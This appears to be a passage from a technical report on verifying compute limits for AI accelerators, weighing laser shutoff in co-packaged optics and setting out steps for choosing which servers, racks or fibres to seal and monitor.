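Most co-packaged engines can't send data without light from an external laser source, so a verifier might try to control the lasers. This is an inference from how the hardware works. Converge Digest describes remote laser management in OCI as a way to run the optical engines, not as a tool for governance.

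The most plausible use of the laser modules is as an off switch. The verifier would seal them in a compartment and control their power. If the operator broke the agreement, the verifier could turn off the lasers and stop all outgoing data on the links that depend on them. The verifier wouldn't need access to confidential data, because the laser light carries none before it reaches the optical engine.

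The operator could get around this by connecting another laser. OCI's modules follow an industry standard, so replacements should be easy to obtain. The verifier would therefore have to seal both the modules and the fibres that connect them to the engines, but technicians would need regular access to replace failed lasers. Even with the lasers off, the package's electrical connections would still work, and light from the far end could still bring data in.

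Controlling the lasers is also too crude a way to enforce finer limits. To hold a GPU with 14.4 Tb/s of optical bandwidth to an average of 1 MB/s by switching its lasers on and off, a verifier could leave them on for only about 0.05 seconds per day. Dimming the lasers wouldn't keep links short either, because an extra 500 metres of fibre loses less light than a single connector.

The option may also disappear. Counterpoint Research reports that NVIDIA is developing optical chips with built-in lasers, although it expects the first Feynman designs to use external ones.

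### Choosing a boundary

A buyer or verifier can choose a boundary using the steps below. For most systems on sale in late 2026, they can decide at step 2.

1. List all of the accelerator's connections, including those to storage, the host, management and any memory outside the package. For each one, find out where the data turns into light and who controls the far end.

2. If the fast links leave the accelerator package over copper and no fibres leave the scale-up switches, seal the server. If copper joins several servers into one scale-up group, seal the rack. This applies both to pluggable optics and to co-packaged optics on scale-out switches. With co-packaged switches, also agree on how technicians will replace a whole switch when an engine fails.

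3. If fibres leave the scale-up switches, decide how many racks may work as one group. For a single rack, block and seal the fibre connectors on the scale-up switches. For several racks, put them in one guarded area, seal the fibres between them, and apply the bandwidth cap to the whole group.

4. If fibres leave the accelerator package, ask for evidence on four points:
   - The chip exchanges no data with a device that hasn't authenticated itself.
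   - The same rule covers the host connection and any network card.
   - The operator can't change the list of approved partners alone.
   - An independent laboratory has tried to break into the package.

If any of this evidence is missing, the server or rack needs sealing as well. Sealing individual servers works only if the verifier also controls the fibres between them.

5. If the verifier needs to observe traffic, order the splitters with the system and test every link with them in place. Decide before buying the chips whether the monitored links will be unencrypted or how the prover will keep the keys.
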